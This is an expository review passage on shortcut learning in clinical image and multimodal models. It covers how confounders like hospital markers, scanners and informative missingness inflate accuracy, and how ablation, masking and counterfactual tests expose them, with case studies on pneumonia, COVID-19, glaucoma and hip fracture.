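# Shortcut learning in clinical models that combine images with patient-reported data

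## Shortcuts, confounders and the ways to test what a model relies on

A clinical prediction model takes data about a patient and returns the probability that they have a given disease. Many such models are neural networks, which developers train on thousands of past cases, each labeled as disease or no disease. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. Some models take only an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of the skin. Others also take what the patient reported or what an examiner wrote down. Each kind of input is called a modality, and a multimodal model makes one prediction from two or more modalities.

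A label records whether a patient was ill, but not which part of the input shows it. Using any pattern that separates ill from healthy patients in the training data will therefore lower a model's training error, even if the pattern has nothing to do with the disease. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease and may fail elsewhere.

### A small example

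Suppose a hospital X-rays the chests of 1,000 people. Of these, 200 are ward patients too ill to stand, so staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine that adds a small marker to the corner of each image. Half of these patients have pneumonia. The other 800 walk into the radiology department, where the machine leaves no marker, and 40 of them have pneumonia. The ward is a confounder, a variable linked to both the input and the diagnosis. The marker is an acquisition artefact, a trace that the equipment or procedure leaves in an image. A model that labels every marked image as pneumonia takes a shortcut.

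A model that relied only on the portable-machine marker would look respectable by the usual measure, the AUC. This is the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The hospital has 140 patients with pneumonia and 860 without. The patient with pneumonia scores higher in 76,000 of the 120,400 possible pairs and lower in 4,000, and the rest are ties. The AUC is therefore 0.80, even though the model uses no information about the lungs. In a hospital that uses the portable machine for everybody, all patients would get the same score and the AUC would be 0.5.

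Testing a model on a random held-back portion of the cases does not reveal shortcuts, because the held-back patients come from the same ward and department as the training patients. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated this by training a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. Judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) and going by position all fit those pictures equally well. The network learned position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes a test on similar data but fails on systematically different data. They add that larger datasets do not solve the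 problem, since a bias in how people collect cases persists however many they collect.

Many shortcuts are already known for chest X-rays. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, list markers that differ between care settings; the patient's age, sex and body size, all of which a network can estimate from the image; and devices such as pacemakers and tubes, which are often easier to detect than the illness that led to their use.

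### What answers and signs bring in

A questionnaire and a photograph have to take a common form before one model can use both. Part of the network, the encoder, turns the image into a list of numbers. The answers are easy to write as numbers, such as 1 for yes, 0 for no, or an age in years. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) distinguishes early fusion, which joins the inputs before a single network processes them, from late fusion, in which each type of input has its own network and only the results are combined. Many designs lie in between. A vision-language model, which takes images and free text and answers in text, divides both into short units and joins them into one sequence. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one for *UniMod*. Its input is a photograph of the back of the eye, converted into 256 such units, followed by the clinical note and a question about the disease. The relative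 probability of "Yes" and "No" as the next word serves as the diagnosis.

The non-image input comes from both the patient and a clinician. Patient-reported data include symptoms, history, habits and pain scores. Examiner-recorded signs are findings that a clinician observes and writes down, such as crackling sounds in the chest or whether a skin lesion is raised. Either type of data can indirectly reveal the diagnosis to the model.

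Patients' answers are distorted mainly by when they are given. Someone who fills in a questionnaire after learning that they have pneumonia will search their memory for a cough, and may date it earlier than they would have a week before, while a healthy volunteer has no reason to search. The answer "cough for more than ten days" then partly records the diagnosis. Similarly, a doctor who has already seen a shadow on the X-ray listens longer for crackles and is more ready to record them. If staff ask about the colour of the phlegm only when they suspect a chest infection, a filled-in field points to pneumonia whatever the answer is. Statisticians call this informative missingness. Software must put some code in the empty cell, so the model receives this information along with the answers.

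Free text reveals the diagnosis more openly. In the glaucoma records that Gu and colleagues used, 98.6 per cent of the clinical notes contained the word "glaucoma", and 15.2 per cent contained a phrase such as "has glaucoma" although the patient's label was negative, because the text was left over from older records. The researchers deleted the disease name, drug names and names of operations before training. This removes explicit statements of the diagnosis but leaves signs that the clinician suspected it. One of their test notes still mentioned "optic disc cupping", which is a legitimate sign of glaucoma, but examiners also look for it and record it more carefully when they already suspect the disease.

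### When reliance is a fault

Reliance is how much a model's output depends on an input, whether or not that dependence is justified. Relying mostly on patients' answers does not by itself mean that a model is using a shortcut. A doctor who suspects pneumonia should ask about fever and cough before ordering an X-ray. Researchers also disagree about whether a model should rely equally on all its inputs. *PDMP* (2026), a proposal for training multimodal networks, argues that the modality that performs best on its own should get priority, and that forcing a balance can reduce accuracy.

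*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) describes shortcut features as those whose association with the disease is present in training but disappears, or even reverses, in deployment. Fever accompanies pneumonia for biological reasons and will do so in the next hospital, whereas a marker on the image may accompany it because of where one hospital keeps its machines. Answers and signs can be either sound evidence or shortcuts, and the wording of a question does not determine which. For example, the answer to "How long have you had a cough?" is sound evidence if patients give it on arrival both in the training data and in use, but it is a shortcut if the training patients answered after their diagnosis and future patients will answer before theirs.

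Even a link that holds everywhere can do harm if the user counts the same fact again. Suppose a patient's odds of pneumonia are 1 to 9 (10 per cent) before fever is considered, and fever multiplies the odds by four. A model that is given the fever as an input, and finds nothing in the image either way, correctly returns odds of 4 to 9 (31 per cent). The doctor assumes the output reflects only the X-ray, remembers that the patient has a fever, and multiplies by four again, reaching odds of 16 to 9 (64 per cent). The error comes from combining the model's score with the doctor's own adjustment, not from a shortcut in the model. The remedy is to tell the reader what went into the score, or to supply a score from the image alone.

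### Why training favours the easier input

Training reduces the error in whatever way is fastest. Once the model can predict most of the labels from one modality, little error remains to train the encoder for the other, so that encoder stays only partly trained.

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) hypothesised that a multimodal network comes to rely on the modality it can learn from fastest and does not then learn the others. To measure the effect, they took a trained network with one branch per modality, cut the connection between the branches, and recorded the share of accuracy each branch lost. In a network for recognising hand gestures from colour and depth video, the colour branch lost 63 per cent of its accuracy without the depth information, while the depth branch lost 1 per cent without the colour information.

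The study's clearest demonstration uses handwritten digits. Each example paired a grey image with a coloured one, and the colour nearly determined the digit in the training set but was hardly related to it in the test set. A network that received only the grey images reached 99 per cent accuracy, while one that received both reached 45 per cent. A training scheme that sped up learning from the neglected grey images raised that to 91 per cent. The digit dataset was designed to produce this failure, though. Greedy learning does little harm while the favoured input stays reliable, as it did at test time in the study's two other datasets. There, ordinary joint training beat the best single modality by about one and two percentage points.

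Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, reached a similar conclusion by proof. They showed that joint training of a simplified late-fusion network leaves some modalities unlearned, even though the same network learns each of them well when trained on it alone. In their account, the network learns whichever modality happens to align better with its random initial weights. This seems to conflict with the claim that the network favours the modality it learns faster, but both can be true if speed decides between unequal inputs and chance decides between equal ones. A control experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests this, because when they gave a network two identical copies of one input, the imbalance did not consistently favour either copy across repeated runs. A retrained copy of a model may therefore rely on a different modality from the copy that was audited.

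Good overall accuracy does not show that a model is robust. *GeoBalance* (2026) notes that a model can score well on the standard test while relying almost entirely on one modality, and then perform poorly when that modality is corrupted, missing or in conflict with the others.

### Removing an input

Ablation means removing an input and measuring what changes. Researchers can remove the input before training or at test time, and the two procedures measure different things.

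Ablation can be done by retraining or at test time. Training one new model on the images alone and another on the answers alone shows how much information each input holds. Blanking out one input to the finished multimodal model shows how much that model uses it. Gu and colleagues did both on the glaucoma data, with the cleaned notes. Their vision-language model reached an AUC of 0.734 when retrained on photographs alone, so the photographs did hold information about glaucoma. It reached 0.814 on notes alone, but only 0.716 when trained on both in the standard way. Removing the photographs from this jointly trained model at test time lowered its AUC from 0.716 to 0.703, while removing the notes lowered it to 0.627. Gu and colleagues describe both drops as sharp, but the first is small. The model relied mainly on the notes and had learned little from the photographs.

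Test-time ablation also has a weakness, because it feeds the model input unlike anything in its training. If zeros replace an X-ray, the network processes them as a very unusual X-ray, and this alone may change the output. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) measured how much the choice of replacement matters in a model that predicts survival with brain tumours from tissue slides and gene activity. For the same model, the measured share of the output that depended on the two inputs jointly was 3.03 per cent when the missing input was filled with the average over all patients, 3.51 per cent with values from randomly chosen patients, and 12.13 per cent with zeros.

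Replacing a patient's values with another patient's is less strange than replacing them with zeros, but it can still produce impossible patients, such as one with an eighty-year-old's X-ray and a child's answers. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that any importance score from unrestricted shuffling is flawed because it depends on the model's behaviour where there were no data. Restricting the shuffle to plausible combinations fixes this, but an input that the model ignores can then receive credit because it correlates with one that the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which addresses the related problem of dividing a prediction among its inputs, concludes that neither approach is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose.

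Neither form of ablation identifies the cue a model uses. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their results show which input the decision depends on, but not which details within that input are spurious. For example, a model that relies on the X-ray may be relying on the lung or on the marker.

### Matching patients and changing one thing

A matched test set can help show whether a model relies on the lung or the marker. In such a set, patients with and without the disease are alike on the suspected confounders. For the hospital above, the set would include all 100 ward patients with pneumonia and the 100 ward patients without it, plus the 40 walk-in patients with pneumonia and 40 of the healthy walk-in patients. The marker would then be equally common among patients with and without pneumonia. The score of the model that reads only the marker would fall from 0.80 to 0.5, while a model that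 had learned about lungs would keep most of its score.

Matching here shrinks the test set from 1,000 patients to 280, and it works only for confounders that somebody suspected and recorded. It can also remove valid evidence. Older people get pneumonia more often, so a model that loses accuracy after matching on age may have been using age appropriately.

A counterfactual test changes one input while holding the other fixed, and checks whether the prediction changes as it should. If the answer on fever is switched from yes to no and the X-ray stays the same, the predicted probability of pneumonia should fall. The test can also change a detail within an image. Palepu and Beam stamped symbols onto chest X-rays so that in training each symbol usually accompanied one finding, then tested the model on 234 other X-rays. When the symbols were on the patients who had the finding, the average AUC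 was 1.000. When they were on the patients who did not, it was 0.001, meaning the model nearly always ranked patients without the finding above patients with it. On unstamped X-rays the model scored 0.872, against 0.866 for a model trained without any symbols, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the problem. Further training on a small set of clean X-rays raised the worst figure only to 0.012. The experiment shows how completely a model can rely on a shortcut, but it does not measure how common shortcuts are, and Palepu and Beam concede that the planted link was stronger than most real ones.

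A counterfactual test is reliable only if the edit changes nothing else in the image, which is harder to ensure when adding a real finding than when adding a stamp. Cooke and colleagues used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, and found that existing models then raised their predictions for other diseases as well. Part of that rise may be correct, because radiologists who inspected the edited images saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50 per cent of those generated from prompts for an unrelated condition.

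### The four-cell comparison

Ablation results are easiest to read when all the combinations stand side by side. Let v be the performance of a model with a given set of inputs. There are four cells: neither input, image only, answers only, and both. The interaction is

v(both) − v(image) − v(answers) + v(neither).

Hu and colleagues use this formula with accuracy as v. For the empty cell, v(neither), they use the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. With AUC, the empty cell is 0.5 because a model without input gives every patient the same score. The formula compares the gain from adding the image to the answers, v(both) − v(answers), with the gain from using the image alone, v(image) − v(neither).

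A positive value means that the inputs contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions. This happens when one input changes the meaning of the other. For example, the same shadow suggests pneumonia in a patient with two days of fever and an old scar in a patient without fever. *MSCR* (2026) argues that a model that relies too heavily on one modality tends to miss such information. A value of zero means that each input adds the same amount with or without the other. A negative value usually means that the inputs overlap. For example, if a patient reports breathlessness and the X-ray shows the fluid that causes it, the second fact adds less once the first is known.

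The glaucoma figures depend a lot on how one fills the cells. The last column below is calculated from the AUCs that Gu and colleagues report. The bottom row shows their own training method, which trains the model to predict the disease from each input separately as well as from both together.

| How the single-input cells were obtained | Neither | Image only | Notes only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
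| Separate models, each retrained | 0.5 | 0.734 | 0.814 | 0.716 | −0.332 |
| Standard joint model, one input removed at test time | 0.5 | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.716 | −0.114 |
| Joint model with the added training, one input removed at test time | 0.5 | 0.736 | 0.813 | 0.850 | −0.199 |

The large negative value in the top row comes partly from overlap and partly from a joint model that failed to learn what the separate models had learned, and the formula does not separate these two causes. The upper limit of AUC also contributes. For the top row to reach zero, v(both) would have to be 1.048, but AUC cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect joint model would have had a negative interaction. The interaction describes how the inputs combine and does not measure how good a model is. The best model of the three rows, with an AUC of 0.850, has a more negative interaction than the standard model, which has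 an AUC of 0.716.

Swift and colleagues apply the same formula to the output for a single patient, and halve it. In their worked example, a model gives a risk score of 0 with neither input, 0.4 with the tissue slide, 0.6 with the gene data and 1.05 with both, so the interaction before halving is 0.05. These scores are logarithms of relative risks, and the same calculation on the relative risks themselves gives 0.54. The researchers therefore stayed with the logarithmic scale, and an interaction reported without its scale means little. Across four ways of fusing the real data, they found interactions of only 3 to 5 per cent of the total, with the highest share in the model that predicted worst. Two inputs can improve a prediction through their additive effects alone, even when one contributes a scanner marker and the other a symptom that the patient recalled after the diagnosis.

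## Chest X-ray models that recognise the hospital instead of the disease

A model that combines a chest X-ray with a patient's answers needs an encoder for the X-ray, and that encoder can learn any shortcut that an image-only model can. Studies of image-only models therefore show which shortcuts a multimodal model may learn.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, asked whether a model trained at one hospital would work at another. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2 per cent) than in those from NIH (1.2 per cent) or Indiana (1.0 per cent). Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable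 machines on the wards. The software that labelled these images from Mount Sinai's radiology reports also counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Within each hospital, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The pooled AUC was higher because it also compared patients from different hospitals. In roughly 73 per cent of all pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that scoring patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, would give an AUC of 0.861. To reach 0.931, the network must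 have ranked nearly all of the pairs from different hospitals correctly.

Pooling the hospitals' X-rays did little to help the network distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it within either hospital. Networks trained at a single hospital scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH. Pooling did no apparent harm in Indiana, where the single-hospital networks scored 0.756 and 0.725, but the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The main problem was the score of 0.931, which would have misled anyone deciding whether to buy the model.

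To test whether the gap in pneumonia rates encouraged the shortcut, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five per cent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
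| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of disease, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. Every imbalance in the rates raised its score at the training hospitals and lowered its score in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because the researchers changed the confounder themselves and kept the dataset size and overall disease rate constant.

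A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, because the tokens differed between hospitals. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. They suspect that small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images made this possible.

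Training and using a model in a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

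These experiments show that the hospital and the department were easy to recognise and that the pneumonia network exploited differences between hospitals. They do not show which image features it used to do this.

### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Few hospitals had published images of infected patients, so several groups took their positive cases from one collection and their negative cases from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Mount Sinai and NIH, by contrast, each had at least some positive and some negative cases.

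DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They took 408 positive X-rays from a public repository, which had collected them from websites and figures in scientific papers, and negative X-rays from the NIH collection of 112,120. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team built and audited hundreds of models because random variation in training can produce different models from the same method.

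The detectors performed well on held-back images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The team then trained new detectors on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from one region and one research team had published both. These detectors also performed well on images from their own dataset but poorly on images from elsewhere. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets dated from different periods.

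DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. More complex networks might be more prone to learn confounders, but simpler ones showed the same drop. The Spanish positive cases might also have been harder to detect, because some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. But the drop persisted when they counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

To find the cues, the researchers first used saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows left over from published figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. They then trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed how dense the lungs looked, which can reflect a real sign of COVID-19, but it also altered the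 markers and the brightness of the borders.

A counterfactual test confirmed two of these cues. In one reported example, swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million and divided those for the positive patient by about 280. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive patient's score as much, and only four raised the negative patient's score more. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures describe single images, so they show that the cues could change a prediction but do not measure how much each contributed to overall accuracy.

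External testing can miss a shortcut that also works at the second hospital. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector could gain accuracy at both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues therefore inferred that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of the disease. They measured the half that was lost in external testing, but not how much of the remaining half also came from shortcuts.

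A common remedy is to train the network so that nobody can tell from its internal representation where an image came from. This also fails when collection and diagnosis match perfectly. If every positive image comes from one place, removing all information about the place also removes the information about the disease. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science department, that existing corrections can work on weaker associations but fail on a perfect one.

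The study probably came before these detectors had caused much harm. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

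### Hiding the lungs

Both studies depended on researchers noticing a particular cue or obtaining images from another hospital. A masking experiment only requires someone to mark where the evidence of disease should be. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Mask of Truth*, using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, which also supplied DeGrave's Spanish negatives. They looked for five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue, air around the lung and fluid around the lung.

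Software had already outlined the lungs in each image. The researchers made five versions of the dataset and trained networks on each:

- the full X-ray;
- the X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their outline;
- the X-ray with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out;
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline;
- only the rectangle around the lungs.

The rectangles were necessary because a lung-shaped hole still shows the shape of the lung. A rectangle is larger, so it also removes much of the heart and the tissue around the lungs.

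When training and test images were masked the same way, every version performed well, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.93 for fluid around the lungs. Pneumonia was harder to predict, but the networks still reached 0.74 with the whole rectangle hidden. A simple statistical model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the beam scored 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the edges of the image contained predictive information beyond those three facts.

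Next, instead of retraining the networks, the researchers took those trained on full X-rays and tested them on masked images, a method called test-time ablation. For all five conditions, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. For pneumonia, collapsed tissue and fluid, they scored close to or below chance when only the lungs were visible. Scores approached those for full X-rays only after the researchers widened the visible area well beyond the lungs.

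The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the poor result on lungs alone may come partly from unfamiliar input. Sourget and colleagues measured how similar the network's internal representations of the masked and full images were, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The score was 0.90 with the lungs removed and 0.76 with only the lungs left, so the lungs-only images were less like full X-rays to the network. This objection does not apply to the retrained networks, which could predict the labels from the surroundings alone.

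Images with the lungs blacked out can still show real signs of disease, because the heart remains visible and fluid can collect outside the blacked-out area. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 images across all the versions. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart. This is a rough check, with one reader and few images, but it makes it unlikely that the networks relied mainly on signs a doctor would recognise.

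The researchers also looked for individual cues. In one X-ray, a pacemaker raised the predicted probability of an enlarged heart, although the network also used the heart itself. In X-rays with the lungs hidden, the areas that influenced the prediction were at the edges of the image and contained nothing the researchers could identify.

### Why the glaucoma photographs passed

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and in particular from the size of its central hollow, the cup, relative to the disc. The networks behaved as they should if they were diagnosing from the disc. They scored 0.68 on full photographs and 0.78 on the disc alone, but 0.58 with the disc hidden and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, with a rectangle around it hidden.

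The masking test can only find shortcuts outside the hidden region, though, and a further experiment suggested one inside it, the size of the whole disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma. When the researchers enlarged the visible disc area in photographs of only the healthy or only the ill patients, the AUC of the networks trained on discs alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest step. The enlargement also brought in some surrounding tissue, so size was not the only change. Even so, a network that used disc size would have passed the masking test, and disc size varies between populations. The photographs also came from three cameras, whose images had visibly different borders. With so few images and an AUC of only 0.68, the networks may not have learned much at all, including shortcuts.

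Training a network to focus on the lungs can only partly prevent it from recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital in most regions of the image. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a second network to distinguish the classifier's heat map from an outline of the lungs, and penalise the classifier when the two are easy to tell apart. They report that the classifier then focuses more on the lungs and is more robust. Such training can discourage the classifier from using a metal token in the corner of the image, but it does not address a scanner's contrast, which affects the lungs too.

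### Adding a disease to a real X-ray

RoentMod, the image editor that Cooke and colleagues built, changes the disease shown in an X-ray while leaving the whole image visible. It combines two existing programs without further training, one that generates chest X-rays from written descriptions and one that edits photographs. The editor first compresses a patient's X-ray into a compact code and adds a limited amount of random noise. A network then removes the noise in small steps, guided by a text such as "right upper lobe mass", and a decoder turns the result back into an image. Because the noise only partly obscures the original, the patient's ribs, heart and outline largely survive when the network adds the finding.

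Two radiologists judged 93 per cent of 800 edited images to be realistic. The requested finding was present in 89 to 99 per cent of the images for six conditions, but in only 76 per cent for emphysema and 70 per cent for small nodules, so the researchers dropped those two. The evidence on how well editing preserved the patient's anatomy was mixed. One measure of image similarity placed the edited X-ray closer to the original than a real follow-up X-ray of the same patient, and another placed it further away.

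The researchers measured how much adding one disease to an X-ray raised the predictions for other diseases. They gave four existing models normal X-rays and their edited copies, and recorded how far each prediction moved up the model's own ranking of patients. Ark+, a large model trained on several collections, was the least affected, yet an added lung mass still moved its predictions for the other findings up by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, another large model, predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points. The editing often enlarges the heart unintentionally, which can explain some of these rises but does not easily explain why fluid in the lungs would change the prediction for a hernia. Cooke and colleagues suggest that the models partly recognise that a patient is ill and therefore raise every score.

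As a remedy, they trained a new model on the NIH X-rays and edited copies of them. The table compares its AUC with that of a public model trained only on real NIH X-rays. Neither model was trained on images from PadChest or CheXpert, a collection from Stanford.

| Finding | NIH, before → after | CheXpert, before → after | PadChest, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 → 0.950 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.890 → 0.907 |
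| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 → 0.901 | 0.702 → 0.762 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 → 0.909 | 0.822 → 0.851 | 0.832 → 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 → 0.746 | 0.525 → 0.549 | 0.664 → 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 → 0.922 | not recorded | 0.784 → 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 → 0.854 | 0.565 → 0.578 | 0.841 → 0.833 |

Most of the gains were smaller at the new hospitals, and for pneumonia they almost vanished. Training on more real data helped more than adding edited images. Ark+ scored 0.748 for pneumonia on CheXpert and 0.877 on PadChest, though it still showed off-target reliance. The two models in the table may also differ in training details other than the edited images, so the edits may not account for the whole improvement.

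The retrained model largely stopped raising its predictions for diseases that had not been added to the image. But every edited image had exactly one added disease, and the model learned to underestimate a second disease once it had detected a first, although real patients often have several.

Edited pairs could also weaken hospital shortcuts, because the ill and healthy versions of one X-ray come from the same machine and carry the same marker. But they could introduce a new artefact, because only the ill version has been edited. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that edits may leave changes too subtle for a radiologist to see. The model's better scores on unedited X-rays from other hospitals suggest that it did not depend mainly on such traces.

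### Searching the encoder's output for confounders

All these tests need access to the images, and most need a new model or a new set of images. Another kind of audit needs only the embedding, the list of numbers that an encoder produces for each image. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 20 such methods in one free program. It mainly tests whether an attribute, such as the patient's sex, can still be predicted from the embedding among patients with the same diagnosis. If it can, any model built on that encoder could use it.

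The program's main contribution is to run many detectors and count how many agree. In artificial data with no shortcut, three detectors reported one every time. Requiring agreement from at least seven of the twelve detectors in that test removed the false alarms. The detectors also differed in what they found in chest X-rays. A simple classifier trained on the embedding readily recovered the patient's sex but not their race, while other methods flagged both. An auditor who used only the simple classifier would have concluded that the encoder held no information about race.

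The results on real X-rays are weaker than the raw counts suggest, because three of the thirteen methods always raise an alarm. Across seven encoders applied to CheXpert, six to eight methods flagged sex, or three to five of the ten that remain when those three are excluded. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, two or three of those ten flagged it. Age and race produced exactly the same pattern of alarms within each encoder, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to yes-or-no thresholds that hide differences in strength.

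Even a unanimous alarm would show only that the embedding contains information about sex. Cajas and colleagues say that it would not prove that a diagnostic model uses the information or that patients come to harm. Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital almost perfectly, but they still needed the experiment with altered pneumonia rates to show that a model would use that information for diagnosis. The program also works only for attributes that somebody has recorded. Cajas and colleagues mention that the scanner model can strongly predict the label in hip fracture X-rays, but their own chest X-ray tests covered only sex, age and race, not scanner or hospital. They have not yet tested the program on embeddings that combine images with other data.

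### Whether clinical data would help

Doctors also use a patient's history and symptoms to diagnose pneumonia, and Zech and colleagues list the lack of this information as a limitation of their study. The resident who read the masked images often could not decide even on complete X-rays, because nothing indicated the direction of the beam. Sourget and colleagues suggest that this lack of context may push a model towards cues such as pacemakers, and that a multimodal model might need them less. Reports of fever and cough would supply some of the evidence that the model otherwise has to find in the image.

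However, the added data may contain the same confounder. If only the wards record a patient's temperature every four hours, a model can identify the ward from the filled-in fields as reliably as from the scanner, and blacking out the X-ray will not remove those fields. Sourget and colleagues leave open whether additional modalities would introduce new shortcuts.

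## Hip fracture: X-rays combined with reported pain, falls and hospital records

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) separated facts about the patient from facts about the hospital and measured what each added to hip X-rays. The images came from Mount Sinai, where a network had already identified which department a chest X-ray came from.

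### Pain and falls as the hospital recorded them

The researchers collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients, taken between 2008 and 2016. Software used the radiologist's report to label an image positive if it showed a fracture anywhere, and negative if the report mentioned none. Only 779 images (3 per cent) were positive.

Five variables describe the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. Another 14 describe how the hospital handled the case, including the department, the scanner, the technician, the date, whether the order was marked as a priority, and how long the patient waited for the X-ray. To predict fractures, the researchers used only facts that the hospital already had when it took the image, which excluded, for example, the time until a radiologist interpreted it.

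The data on pain and falls came from software that searched the written reason for each X-ray, not from patient questionnaires. A patient in pain whose doctor wrote only "fall" was therefore recorded as having no pain. Patients with a fracture were more likely than those without one to have a recent fall on record, but less likely to have pain recorded. Half of all test X-rays came with a mention of pain, compared with about 28 per cent of those with a fracture, judging by the study's matched samples.

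Hip fractures are painful, so the low figure for reported pain probably reflects how doctors write X-ray orders. When a patient has fallen and cannot stand, the doctor need only write "fall" as the reason, whereas an outpatient with an arthritic hip comes in because of pain. If so, a model that treats the absence of pain as a sign of fracture has learned how doctors fill in forms, an example of informative missingness. It would make mistakes in a clinic where patients answer a question about pain themselves.

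### What the X-ray gives away

The image model used a network already trained on everyday photographs to turn each X-ray, shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, into 2,048 numbers. The researchers condensed these into ten, choosing the combinations that varied most from one X-ray to the next. They then fitted a separate logistic regression for fracture and for each of the 19 other variables. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

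All 20 models performed better than chance. The scanner model had an AUC of 1.00, although it only had to distinguish the two most common scanners, and the manufacturer model had an AUC of 0.98. The models predicted the priority of the order from the X-ray about as well as they predicted fracture, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.78. Fifteen of the 19 other variables were associated with fracture, and the remaining four were associated with it on at least one scanner, so nearly everything a model could detect in the image could help it predict fracture.

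The condensing step made shortcuts more likely because it keeps whatever differs most between images, and a thin fracture line changes far fewer pixels than a scanner's contrast does. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the image information used in the regression was largely about equipment.

### Retraining with different inputs

Badgeley and colleagues trained a separate model on each combination of inputs and tested them all on the same 5,970 X-rays, including 207 with a fracture.

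| Inputs | AUC |
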